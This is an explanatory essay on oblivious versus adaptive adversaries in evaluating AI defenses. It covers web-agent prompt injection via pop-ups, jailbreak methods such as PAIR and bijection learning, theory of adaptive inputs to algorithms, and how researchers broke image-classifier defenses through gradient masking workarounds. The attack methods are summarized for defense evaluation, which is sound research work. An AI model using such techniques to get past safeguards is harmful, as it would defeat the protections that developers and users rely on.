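# Oblivious and adaptive adversaries in AI safety claims

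## Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Developers protect AI systems with defenses, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its replies. Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attacks work. A low count directly shows that the defense stopped most of those attacks. It is evidence for the stronger claim, that the defense will stop attackers, only if someone in the test studied the defense and looked for a way past it, as attackers will.

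In security and the theory of algorithms, an adversary is whoever chooses the inputs that a system has to withstand. An *oblivious adversary* uses the same attacks regardless of the defense and how it responds. An *adaptive adversary* chooses attacks after the defender has settled on a defense, using knowledge of that defense, its responses, or both.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of adversary for web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. The attack is a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice but has a button that leads somewhere harmful. The non-adaptive attacker knows the website and the user's task but not the defense, and shows one default pop-up. The adaptive attacker also knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules. It can rewrite the pop-up for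 up to ten rounds, reading the feedback each time, but it must aim for the same harmful action throughout. Across 21 defense configurations, the adaptive attacker got the agent to complete that action about 92% of the time on average.

### Attacks, access and threat models

Two attacks on language models come up often. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn it against its user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the attacker is working against the model's designer, as in a jailbreak, or against the user, as in a prompt injection.

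The easy way to test a defense against either kind of adversary is a *static benchmark*, a fixed set of attacks that predates the test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes the drawback that a prompt from such a set never adjusts to the defense, while an attacker who reads the replies can learn where it fails. *Red-teaming* is more open-ended, with people or programs trying to make the system fail by whatever means they can find.

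Either kind of test usually produces an *attack success rate*, but studies calculate it with different denominators. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the share of responses under attack that break the rules and compares it with the rate for the same requests without an attack. Other studies measure the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked. An attacker who gets ten tries at each of 100 tasks and succeeds once on every task has a success rate of 10% per attempt and 100% per task.

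A *threat model* is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) groups these under goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning similarly. For an image classifier, the threat model might limit the attacker to changing each pixel by a small amount. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may still be informative, but it does not break the defense.

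The main choice about an attacker's access is between *white-box access* to a model's parameters and internal states and *black-box access* to only its inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's probability scores for each possible next piece of text or only the finished text.

### Four meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" bundles four things together, and an evaluation can include some of them without the others.

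In security, an "adaptive" adversary is usually one who knows the defense. Carlini and colleagues use the word for an adversary who adapts to what the defender has done, and they want evaluators to ask why existing attacks fail and how to redesign them. A "zero-knowledge" attacker, by contrast, does not know that there is a defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this kind of attacker and regard stopping one as a bare minimum.

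The order in which the defender and attacker move also matters. A defender has to commit to a design, and an attacker who comes afterwards can respond to it. A static benchmark reverses this order, because the attacks come first and the defender can study them, or even train on them, while building the defense. In a *re-evaluation*, researchers (usually not the defense's designers) test a published defense with attacks made for it, so the attacker moves second again. An attacker who moves second, however, may still know nothing about the defense.

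Another factor is feedback, meaning what the attacker sees after each attempt, which can be quite poor. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) studies attackers who want an application's hidden instructions. They have no copy to compare the output with, so they cannot tell for certain whether an attempt worked. The paper tries three assumptions about feedback. Under one, the attacker practises on instructions that have already leaked from other applications and can score each attempt exactly. Under another, an AI judge guesses from the visible reply whether it contains a leak.

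Feedback is of little use to an attacker without an *attack budget*, the queries, computing time, money or human hours available for exploiting it. Budgets in published tests vary widely. Zhang and colleagues allow ten rounds. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, allows 200 evaluations per test case. By Nasr and colleagues' figures, one well-known automated search for jailbreak text takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how many resources it takes to break.

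Some attacks use only one of these ingredients. PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one language model rewrites prompts after reading another model's replies, uses feedback but needs no knowledge of any particular defense. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran it with 100 harmful requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The strongest of three prompt templates succeeded on 24% of the requests with one round, 47% with two and 69% with three, though some of that rise may come simply from having more tries. Zhang and colleagues mention a defense called WebAgentGuard whose designers tested it with one fixed instruction aimed at the guard, an attack that uses knowledge of the defense but no feedback.

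So readers learn little from a sentence like "we tested adaptive attacks" unless the paper also describes the attacker. *AttriGuard* specifies that its attacker receives a written description of the defense and a summary of the actions it blocked, but never sees the model's internal states.

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, propose separate terms for two of the meanings of "adaptive". An *adapted* attack is the conventional kind, which someone who knows how the defense works configures by hand to evade it. A *self-adaptive* attack, which they also call just "adaptive", adjusts itself as it runs, based on the system's responses. For example, if a defense looks for queries too similar to earlier ones, an attacker who realizes that slightly rotated images may evade it is adapting the attack, while an attack program that learns from the responses how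 far to rotate them is self-adaptive. The distinction is useful but has not been widely adopted, and later papers by Nasr and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use "adaptive" for both.

### "Oblivious" in the theory of algorithms

Theorists of online algorithms gave "oblivious" a narrower sense. An online algorithm must answer each request before it sees the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines the oblivious adversary as one who writes the whole sequence of requests in advance, "based only on the description of the online algorithm". An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones. The paper distinguishes two kinds of adaptive adversary, because it compares the algorithm's cost with the adversary's own cost of serving the same requests. The "online" adversary must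 serve each request when making it, while the "offline" adversary may wait until the end and serve them all at the lowest total cost.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example. A cache holds one of two memory pages, and the adversary requests a page. If the cache holds the other page, the request misses, and the algorithm flips a fair coin to choose which page the cache holds next. An adaptive adversary sees how the coin fell and always requests the absent page, so all $n$ requests miss. An oblivious adversary must commit to a list of requests beforehand, and after every miss the next page on the list has an even chance of being absent. The probability that all $n$ requests miss is therefore $1/2^n$, or 1 in 1,024 for ten requests.

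Both adversaries know the algorithm's code, and the only thing the oblivious one doesn't know is how the coin flips come out. If the algorithm flips no coins, the two adversaries are equivalent, as Ben-David and colleagues observe, because anyone with the code can work out every answer in advance.

In machine learning, "oblivious" usually means unaware of the defense, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use it that way. Such an adversary is much weaker than the theorists' oblivious adversary, who has read the algorithm's code and can pick the worst possible input sequence for it. A theorem about the theorists' adversary holds for every fixed sequence of inputs, including any benchmark written without seeing the algorithm's coin flips, while a good score on one benchmark only shows performance on that benchmark. The theorem's guarantee can still fail once the adversary sees the algorithm's answers,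 and for some problems theorists have proved by how much.

### The average and the maximum

Let $s(a)$ be the share of tasks on which attack $a$ succeeds against a given defense. A static benchmark with a fixed set $B$ of attacks typically reports the average

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{a \in B} s(a).$$

If $T$ is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, an attacker who is free to choose gets the maximum

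$$\max_{a \in T} s(a).$$

If the benchmark's attacks fall within the threat model, the average cannot exceed the maximum, but it doesn't limit how high the maximum can be.

Suppose there are three types of attack, which succeed 0%, 5% and 90% of the time. A benchmark that includes only the first two has an average success rate of 2.5%, but an attacker who can choose among all three will use the third and succeed 90% of the time. Adding the third attack to the benchmark raises the average to only about 32%. Adding another 97 attacks that never work would make the benchmark look far more thorough, but it would lower the average to below 1% while the attacker could still succeed 90% of the time.

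An attacker may do better again by using different attacks on different tasks. Write $s(a,x)$ for 1 if attack $a$ works on task $x$ and 0 if it does not. The attacker who can try everything on every task gets

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in T} s(a,x)\Big],$$

the share of tasks on which at least one attack works. In the example this lies between 90% and 95%, depending on whether the 5% attack succeeds on tasks where the 90% attack fails. Carlini and colleagues recommend this order of operations: take the worst case for each input, then average over inputs.

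Success rates for real attacks can vary just as widely. Maple and colleagues tested bijection learning, a jailbreak method that teaches the model a simple code and then sends the request in that code. They ran it in 36 settings on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, the average success rate across settings was 15.9% and the best setting reached 81%, but every request got through in at least one setting. Llama-3.1-8B resisted better, with an average of 2.7% and a best setting of 17%, but 43% of requests got through in at least one setting. The 2.7% average alone would greatly understate what a patient attacker could do with a method that was already public.

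Researchers report averages partly because a few hundred samples give a decent estimate of a mean. Sampling doesn't work as well for estimating a maximum over a huge space of possible inputs, and random testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An evaluator can search hard for the maximum, and the success rate found is a lower bound on its true value.

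This puts a heavier burden of proof on the defender. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one working attack is enough to show that a defense can fail, while the defender must show that no attack succeeds. At best, an experiment can, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A defender can show more with a *certificate*, a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the system's output.

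### Assuming that the attacker knows the system

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and its theft by the enemy should cause no trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces the modern rule to this one. Only the key, the short, changeable information used to set up the cipher, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

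The reasons were practical. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and the enemy could capture ciphers used in the field. An army can replace a lost key, but if its security depends on keeping the cipher's design secret, it has to replace the whole system everywhere once the design is known, and it may not find out for some time that it needs to. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

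Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They let a defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. For example, the defender may keep secret the random numbers that the system draws anew for each input. A single random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

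Athalye and colleagues drew the same line when they tested a group of image-classifier defenses, most of which they broke. Their white-box attacker knows the full model and the full defense, but not the random choices the system makes at test time. In what it knows, this attacker matches the theorists' oblivious adversary. In machine-learning terms it is still adaptive, because the attack is designed around the defense. An attacker with a complete copy of the model can also run it in private as often as the budget allows, so white-box access provides plenty of feedback even if the deployed system never answers a query.

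## What algorithm theory proves about adaptive inputs

Theorists have proved that an adaptive adversary can do unboundedly more damage than an oblivious one on some problems, and that on others the defender can remove most of the difference by using more memory or more data. "Oblivious" here has the meaning theorists give it, so both adversaries know the algorithm.

### Online algorithms

When a program requests a page that is missing from a full cache, the caching algorithm has to fetch it and evict another. Theorists grade such an algorithm by its *competitive ratio*, which is the number of fetches it makes on the worst sequence of requests, divided by the fewest possible for someone who knew the whole sequence in advance (ignoring a fixed number of extra fetches).

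Suppose the cache holds $K$ pages and there are $K+1$ pages in all. Against a deterministic algorithm, even an oblivious adversary can always request the one page not in the cache, so every request misses. Someone who knew the sequence could always evict the page needed furthest in the future and would miss at most about once every $K$ requests. No deterministic algorithm can therefore achieve a ratio better than $K$.

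A randomized algorithm can do much better against an oblivious adversary. Ben-David and colleagues cite an optimal ratio of $H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$, which is about 5.2 for a cache of 100 pages, compared with 100 for a deterministic algorithm. $H_K$ grows only logarithmically, so the advantage of randomness grows without limit as caches get larger.

This advantage disappears entirely against the adaptive offline adversary, who serves the requests only at the end. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio against this adversary, so does some deterministic algorithm. Their proof treats the problem as a game, which the adversary wins by forcing the algorithm to exceed that ratio. A strategy that beats every deterministic algorithm would also beat every randomized one, because a randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones.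 So if some randomized algorithm achieves the ratio, the adversary has no winning strategy, which means that after every request there is some answer that still leaves the adversary without one. A deterministic algorithm that always gives such an answer achieves the ratio.

Randomness can help a little against the adaptive online adversary, which must serve each request as it makes it instead of waiting until the end. If one algorithm has ratio $c$ against this adversary and another has ratio $d$ against the oblivious one, then some deterministic algorithm has ratio at most $cd$, so randomness improves the ratio at most quadratically. The general proof gives no method for finding the deterministic algorithm, but Ben-David and colleagues construct one, with a slightly worse ratio, for a class of problems that includes caching.

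### A sketch with two secret signs

A caching algorithm's random choices are visible as soon as it evicts a page. In other problems, the random choices stay hidden, and the adversary has to infer them from the algorithm's answers.

A network monitor may need to count packets from $n$ addresses with too little memory for $n$ counters. The counts form a vector $x$. A *linear sketch* multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $A$ with $r$ rows, far fewer than $n$, and stores only the $r$ numbers in $Ax$. When a packet changes one count, the monitor can update $Ax$ without knowing the rest of $x$.

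A common use is to estimate the sum of squares $\|x\|^2 = x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2$, which measures how concentrated the traffic is. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, introduce the subject with a one-row sketch for this, a simple form of the AMS sketch (after Alon, Matias and Szegedy). It assigns each item a secret random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, keeps the signed sum of the counts, and reports the square of that sum. With two items the report is

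$$(s_1x_1 + s_2x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2s_1s_2x_1x_2.$$

If someone fixes $x$ without knowing the signs, $s_1s_2$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the last term averages to zero. For the input $(1,1)$, the sketch outputs 4 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ, which averages to the correct value, 2.

But an attacker who sees the report knows whether the signs agree. If the report was 4, the signs agree, and the attacker changes the counts to $(1000, -1000)$. The signed sum is then zero, so the sketch reports 0, although the true value is 2,000,000. If the report was 0, the signs differ, and the input $(1000, 1000)$ has the same effect.

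A single row is right only on average, so it is a poor estimator even for a fixed input. Real AMS sketches average about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rows, which puts the estimate within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true value with high probability on any fixed input. The extra rows add more secret signs, but *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can still break the sketch with a number of updates proportional to the number of rows. The attacker first adds many copies of one item, then adds new items one at a time and watches the estimate. Each new item should raise the estimate by 1. If it rises by less, the sketch is undercounting that item, so the attacker adds it again. With probability at least 90%, the estimate eventually falls below half the true value. The attacker sees only the estimates and never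 needs to remove an item.

### Why a better matrix does not help

Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that essentially every linear sketch has this weakness. In their setting, the sketch only has to determine whether the length of $x$ is at most 1 or at least some larger number $B$, which is easier than estimating the length. The attacker sees only these yes-or-no answers.

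The sketch is vulnerable because its matrix has fewer rows than columns and therefore maps some nonzero vectors to zero. An attacker who knew the matrix's *row space*, the set of directions it can detect, could send at random either the zero vector or a very long vector orthogonal to the row space. The sketch would store the same zeros in both cases, so no method could use it to tell them apart better than chance.

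To learn the row space, the attacker sends many random vectors of a suitable typical length. The sketch captures only the part of each vector that lies in the row space, so it tends to answer "large" when that part is longer than usual. The vectors that got this answer therefore lean slightly toward the row space. The attacker can collect them and compute the direction they have most in common, which lies almost entirely inside the row space. Repeating this uncovers all but a constant number of the directions the sketch can detect, and by then the sketch must make frequent mistakes.

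The attack works on any sketch with up to $n - O(\log(nB))$ rows, so a designer can rule it out only by storing nearly the whole vector. The attacker needs a number of queries polynomial in $r$ and $B$, in at most $r$ rounds, and can choose all the queries within a round at once. The attack works even if the sketch has unlimited computing time to interpret $Ax$.

Hardt and Woodruff also point out that inputs can become adaptive without an attacker. A grocery store might use a sketch to find its best-selling items and restock accordingly, which changes later sales and therefore the sketch's later inputs.

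### Repairs for streaming algorithms

Drawing a new matrix after each answer doesn't fix this, because the algorithm can't compute the new sketch of $x$ once the earlier part of the stream is gone. Any spare sketches have to run from the beginning of the stream, and each takes up memory.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues introduced *sketch switching*, which makes a small number of spare sketches last. The algorithm runs independent sketches side by side and answers from one at a time. It keeps publishing the same number until the active sketch shows that the number has become too inaccurate. It then publishes a new number from the active sketch and, because that number reveals something about the sketch, switches to the next one. While the published number stays the same, the attacker learns nothing new, so the updates in that period might as well have been fixed in advance.

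The number of sketches needed depends on how often the true value can change substantially. If the stream only adds items, a sum of squares that grows from 1 to 1 million can rise by 10% only about 145 times. In general, the algorithm needs about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log n$ sketches. Woodruff and Zhou describe later methods that remove almost all of the overhead from $\varepsilon$.

Another repair uses *differential privacy*, a set of techniques for adding noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person's record. Here each "record" is the random choices of one sketch, and the algorithm combines the estimates of many sketches so that each answer reveals little about any one sketch's choices. According to *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025), a general method of this kind by Hassidim and colleagues answers $t$ adaptive queries with about $\sqrt{t}$ sketches.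 For 10,000 queries, that is roughly 100 sketches, compared with 10,000 if each query used a fresh one.

Neither method works well when a long stream can also remove items, because the true value can then jump between zero and nonzero many times. Many researchers conjectured that a robust algorithm for such streams would need memory proportional to $n$. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refuted this with an algorithm whose memory grows only polynomially in $\log n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem doesn't apply to this algorithm because it isn't a linear sketch. A linear sketch draws all its randomness at the start, while this algorithm starts new sketches partway through the stream.

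To see how a late sketch can help, let $z$ be the counts before it started and $q$ the changes since then. The quantity to estimate is

$$\|z+q\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|q\|^2 + 2\langle z,q\rangle.$$

An old sketch can estimate the first term and the new one the second. If $q$ points in a direction unrelated to $z$, the last term is close to zero and the sum of the first two is accurate. If the sum has a large error, $q$ must be partly aligned with $z$, so the algorithm can use $q$ to improve its approximation of $z$. Each mistake improves the approximation, which limits the number of mistakes and therefore how much information the old sketch reveals when the algorithm uses it to correct them.

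A follow-up in November, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reduced the memory from about $1/\varepsilon^4$ to about $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its results are verified in the proof checker Lean. For this problem, handling an adaptive adversary therefore takes almost no more memory than handling an oblivious one. But the paper cites another streaming problem for which a robust algorithm provably needs exponentially more memory.

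The November paper also covers a problem in which the secret is a data sample. An analyst asks $k$ questions about a population, each about the average of some quantity, and wants every answer to be within $\alpha$ of the truth. If the analyst chooses questions after seeing earlier answers, later questions can pick out quirks of the sample that don't hold in the population. Using a fresh sample for each question takes about $k/\alpha^2$ data points in total. The new method takes about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$, which is close to the proven minimum. For 10,000 questions and an error of 0.01, that is 20,000 points instead of 100 million, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

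### Corrupted data samples

Adaptivity matters less when the adversary gets only one move. Suppose a learning algorithm requests $n$ data points and an adversary may corrupt 1% of them. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing which points to change, while an oblivious one must choose how to distort the underlying distribution before the sample is drawn.

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm that withstands the oblivious version can be made to withstand the adaptive one by a very simple change. The new algorithm requests a larger sample of $m$ points, picks $n$ of them at random and runs the old algorithm on those. A sample size of

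$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

is enough to ensure that no test can distinguish the two algorithms' results, each under its own adversary, with an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the number of values, including the original, that a corrupted data point can take. An adversary who can only delete points has $d = 2$, since each point either stays or goes.

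The method works because the adversary must corrupt the large sample before the algorithm chooses which points to use. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness, because even an adversary who has read all of it gains at most a polynomial factor in sample size.

That factor can still be large. One of their lower bounds concerns estimating how many different values a distribution can take, when all of them are equally likely. If there are up to $N$ values, about $\sqrt{N}$ samples are enough against an oblivious adversary who deletes points, but about $N$ are needed against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. For example, 10,000 draws from 1 million values contain about 50 matching pairs, and fewer matches would suggest more values. An adaptive adversary who may delete 100 points can usually remove every match, which makes the number of values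 look far larger. An oblivious adversary can barely change the number of matches because it doesn't know which values will repeat.

Blanc and Valiant also cite a result on testing the mean of a Gaussian, where $n$ samples are enough against an oblivious adversary but about $n^{4/3}$ are needed against an adaptive one. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds a smaller gap for deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. The two adversaries require comparable sample sizes in that problem once the share of corrupted data is adjusted slightly.

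If a corrupted point can take infinitely many values, $\ln d$ is infinite and the equivalence theorem gives no bound. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) showed in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that the equivalence can fail in this case. They found a family of distributions that an algorithm can learn from a finite sample when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not from any finite sample when an adaptive adversary does. They call the example "somewhat contrived". Blanc and Valiant argue that $\ln d$ is usually polynomial in $n$ when numbers are stored with finite precision, as they are on computers.

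### Secret randomness and neural networks

The size of the gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries depends largely on whether the adversary can learn the defense's random choices in time to exploit them. A caching algorithm reveals them with every eviction, and a linear sketch leaks them slowly through its answers. Sketch switching replaces the random choices before the adversary has learned enough to do harm, and subsampling makes them after the adversary has finished. An adversary can also gain an advantage without such leaks. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the algorithm never replies to the adversary, whose whole advantage comes from seeing the data before corrupting it.

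Most of these theorems concern an algorithm that provably works on every fixed input, or under every oblivious corruption, and what happens to that guarantee when the adversary adapts. They are not results about neural networks, because an ordinary image classifier or language model has no such guarantee. If a model's parameters are fixed and it makes no random choices, an input that fools it would have fooled it before the attacker received any feedback. Feedback helps the attacker find that input with less searching. How much less depends on the particular network and search method, which the theorems don't address.

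Hardt and Woodruff's attack depends on the sketch being linear, so it does not prove that every network can be broken, and the streaming repairs do not show that all networks can be fixed. Blanc and Valiant's theorem covers corrupted samples, such as poisoned training data, not jailbreak prompts sent to a finished model. Even for training data, its bound is far from practical. With $n = 1{,}000$, $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 5 quadrillion data points, leaving out the unknown constant.

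The idea of leaking randomness applies to some machine-learning defenses that rely on random choices over many rounds. Examples include noise-based certificates for systems that make a sequence of decisions, and methods for deleting training data when users choose what to delete after seeing the model.

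## Image-classifier defenses broken between 2017 and 2020

No theorem settles how much an attacker gains by adapting to a neural network's defense, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They first did this on a large scale with image classifiers. Three re-evaluations between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 published defenses and at least partly defeated 30 of them. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three, and Florian Tramèr led the last. Both later helped Nasr and colleagues test language-model defenses in the same way.

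### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly, and usually imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Many of the tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photos in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. They typically let the attacker change each color value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

With white-box access, the attacker can find such an image by following a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss function $L$ that is large when the classifier is wrong, then calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect it. Every pixel moves a little in the direction that raises the loss, and the attacker repeats this many times:

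$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\text{Proj}$ keeps each pixel's total change within the limit. This attack, *projected gradient descent*, can reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from about 95% to about zero.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

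- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the bare classifier, unaware that there is a detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute and relies on images that fool the substitute also fooling the original.

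Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

The perfect-knowledge attacker could evade all ten detectors. Two of them were neural networks trained to recognize adversarial images, and they caught at least 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together as one function, every attack succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger than before. The limited-knowledge attacker, using a substitute trained on a separate half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time.

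Another detector used a statistical difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images, where natural MNIST pixels are almost always exactly zero and existing attacks had left faint marks. An attacker who knows that the detector relies on these marks can avoid making them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photos, which have no blank border.

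The most resistant detector ran the classifier 30 times with different neurons switched off at random, and flagged images on which the outputs disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They looked into why the attack had failed instead of reporting the result as evidence of robustness, and found that parts of their loss function varied too much in size for gradient descent to work. They wrote a new loss function that rewarded fooling many random versions of the network at once, and the success rate rose to 98%. The detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

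### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven relied on *gradient masking*, which means they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the classifier's errors.

Suppose that brightening one patch of a photo steadily lowers the classifier's score for the correct label until a wrong label scores higher. A gradient attack follows this downward slope. Now suppose the defender rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before classifying the photo, so that the score falls in steps instead. A tiny change to the patch usually has no effect on the rounded photo, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the defender reports high accuracy. But an attacker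 who brightens the patch enough can still make the classifier choose the wrong label.

The attacker needs only a rough idea of which way is down. Each step of a gradient attack has a forward pass, which computes the classifier's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense in the forward pass but replaced the troublesome part with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. They called this *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation*. In the simplest case, the defense processes the image with some function $g$ that changes it very little, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then pretend that $g$ does nothing when computing the gradient of the classifier $f$:

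$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but it is usually close enough.

One of the nine defenses, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers tested it against an attack built for these strings, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

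Randomness can also mask gradients, because a gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0%. In all, they completely defeated six of the seven defenses that masked gradients, and their attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time.

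Gradient masking often leaves signs in a defense's published results. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, and an attack with many steps should beat an attack with one. White-box attacks should also beat black-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The strongest version of thermometer encoding failed this last check in the paper that introduced it. Its accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but 67% under a black-box attack that used adversarial images made for a different model.

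### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. Most of the papers proposing these defenses had included an adaptive attack, though the case notes mention three without an explicit one.

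Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of the field's overall failure rate. But they reported on every defense they initially selected, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

*Mixup inference* is an example of how an adaptive test can go wrong. The defense blends the input with other images before classifying it. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked makes 15 blends and averages the model's outputs on them. Each blend is 60% input and 40% a randomly chosen image that the model assigns to a different class. The designers reasoned that blending would shrink the attacker's changes and move the image away from the point where those changes worked. Their strongest model had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defense. They reported 63.4% accuracy with the defense against an oblivious attack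 and about 57% against an adaptive one.

Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of the small gap between the last two numbers, because an attack designed for a defense should usually do much better than one that ignores it. The designers' code showed that their adaptive attack generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged them. Each came from an attack that didn't work well against the defense, and averaging weak attacks is unlikely to produce a strong one.

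Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack. At every step, they drew new images to blend with, computed the gradient through all the blends, and changed the pixels accordingly. After 50 steps, accuracy had fallen to 43.9%. The defense had appeared to add about 15 percentage points of accuracy under adaptive attack, but it added at most 1.4. The true benefit may be smaller, since the attack took a lot of computation and they did not try to improve it further.

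Other defenses had similar problems. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of six of the thirteen defenses under the designers' attack and under the new one.

| Defense | Designers' attack | New attack | Main change to the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | Average the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Remove calculations that made the gradient unstable |
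| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Take more and larger steps, then add a different type of attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Include the blending in every step |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | Average over the defense's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Aim for each wrong label in turn |

Some of these changes took little insight. The original test of the ensemble-diversity defense stopped its main attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running for 250 steps brought it to 10%. The original test fell short because it hadn't given the attack enough time, not because the attacker knew too little about the defense.

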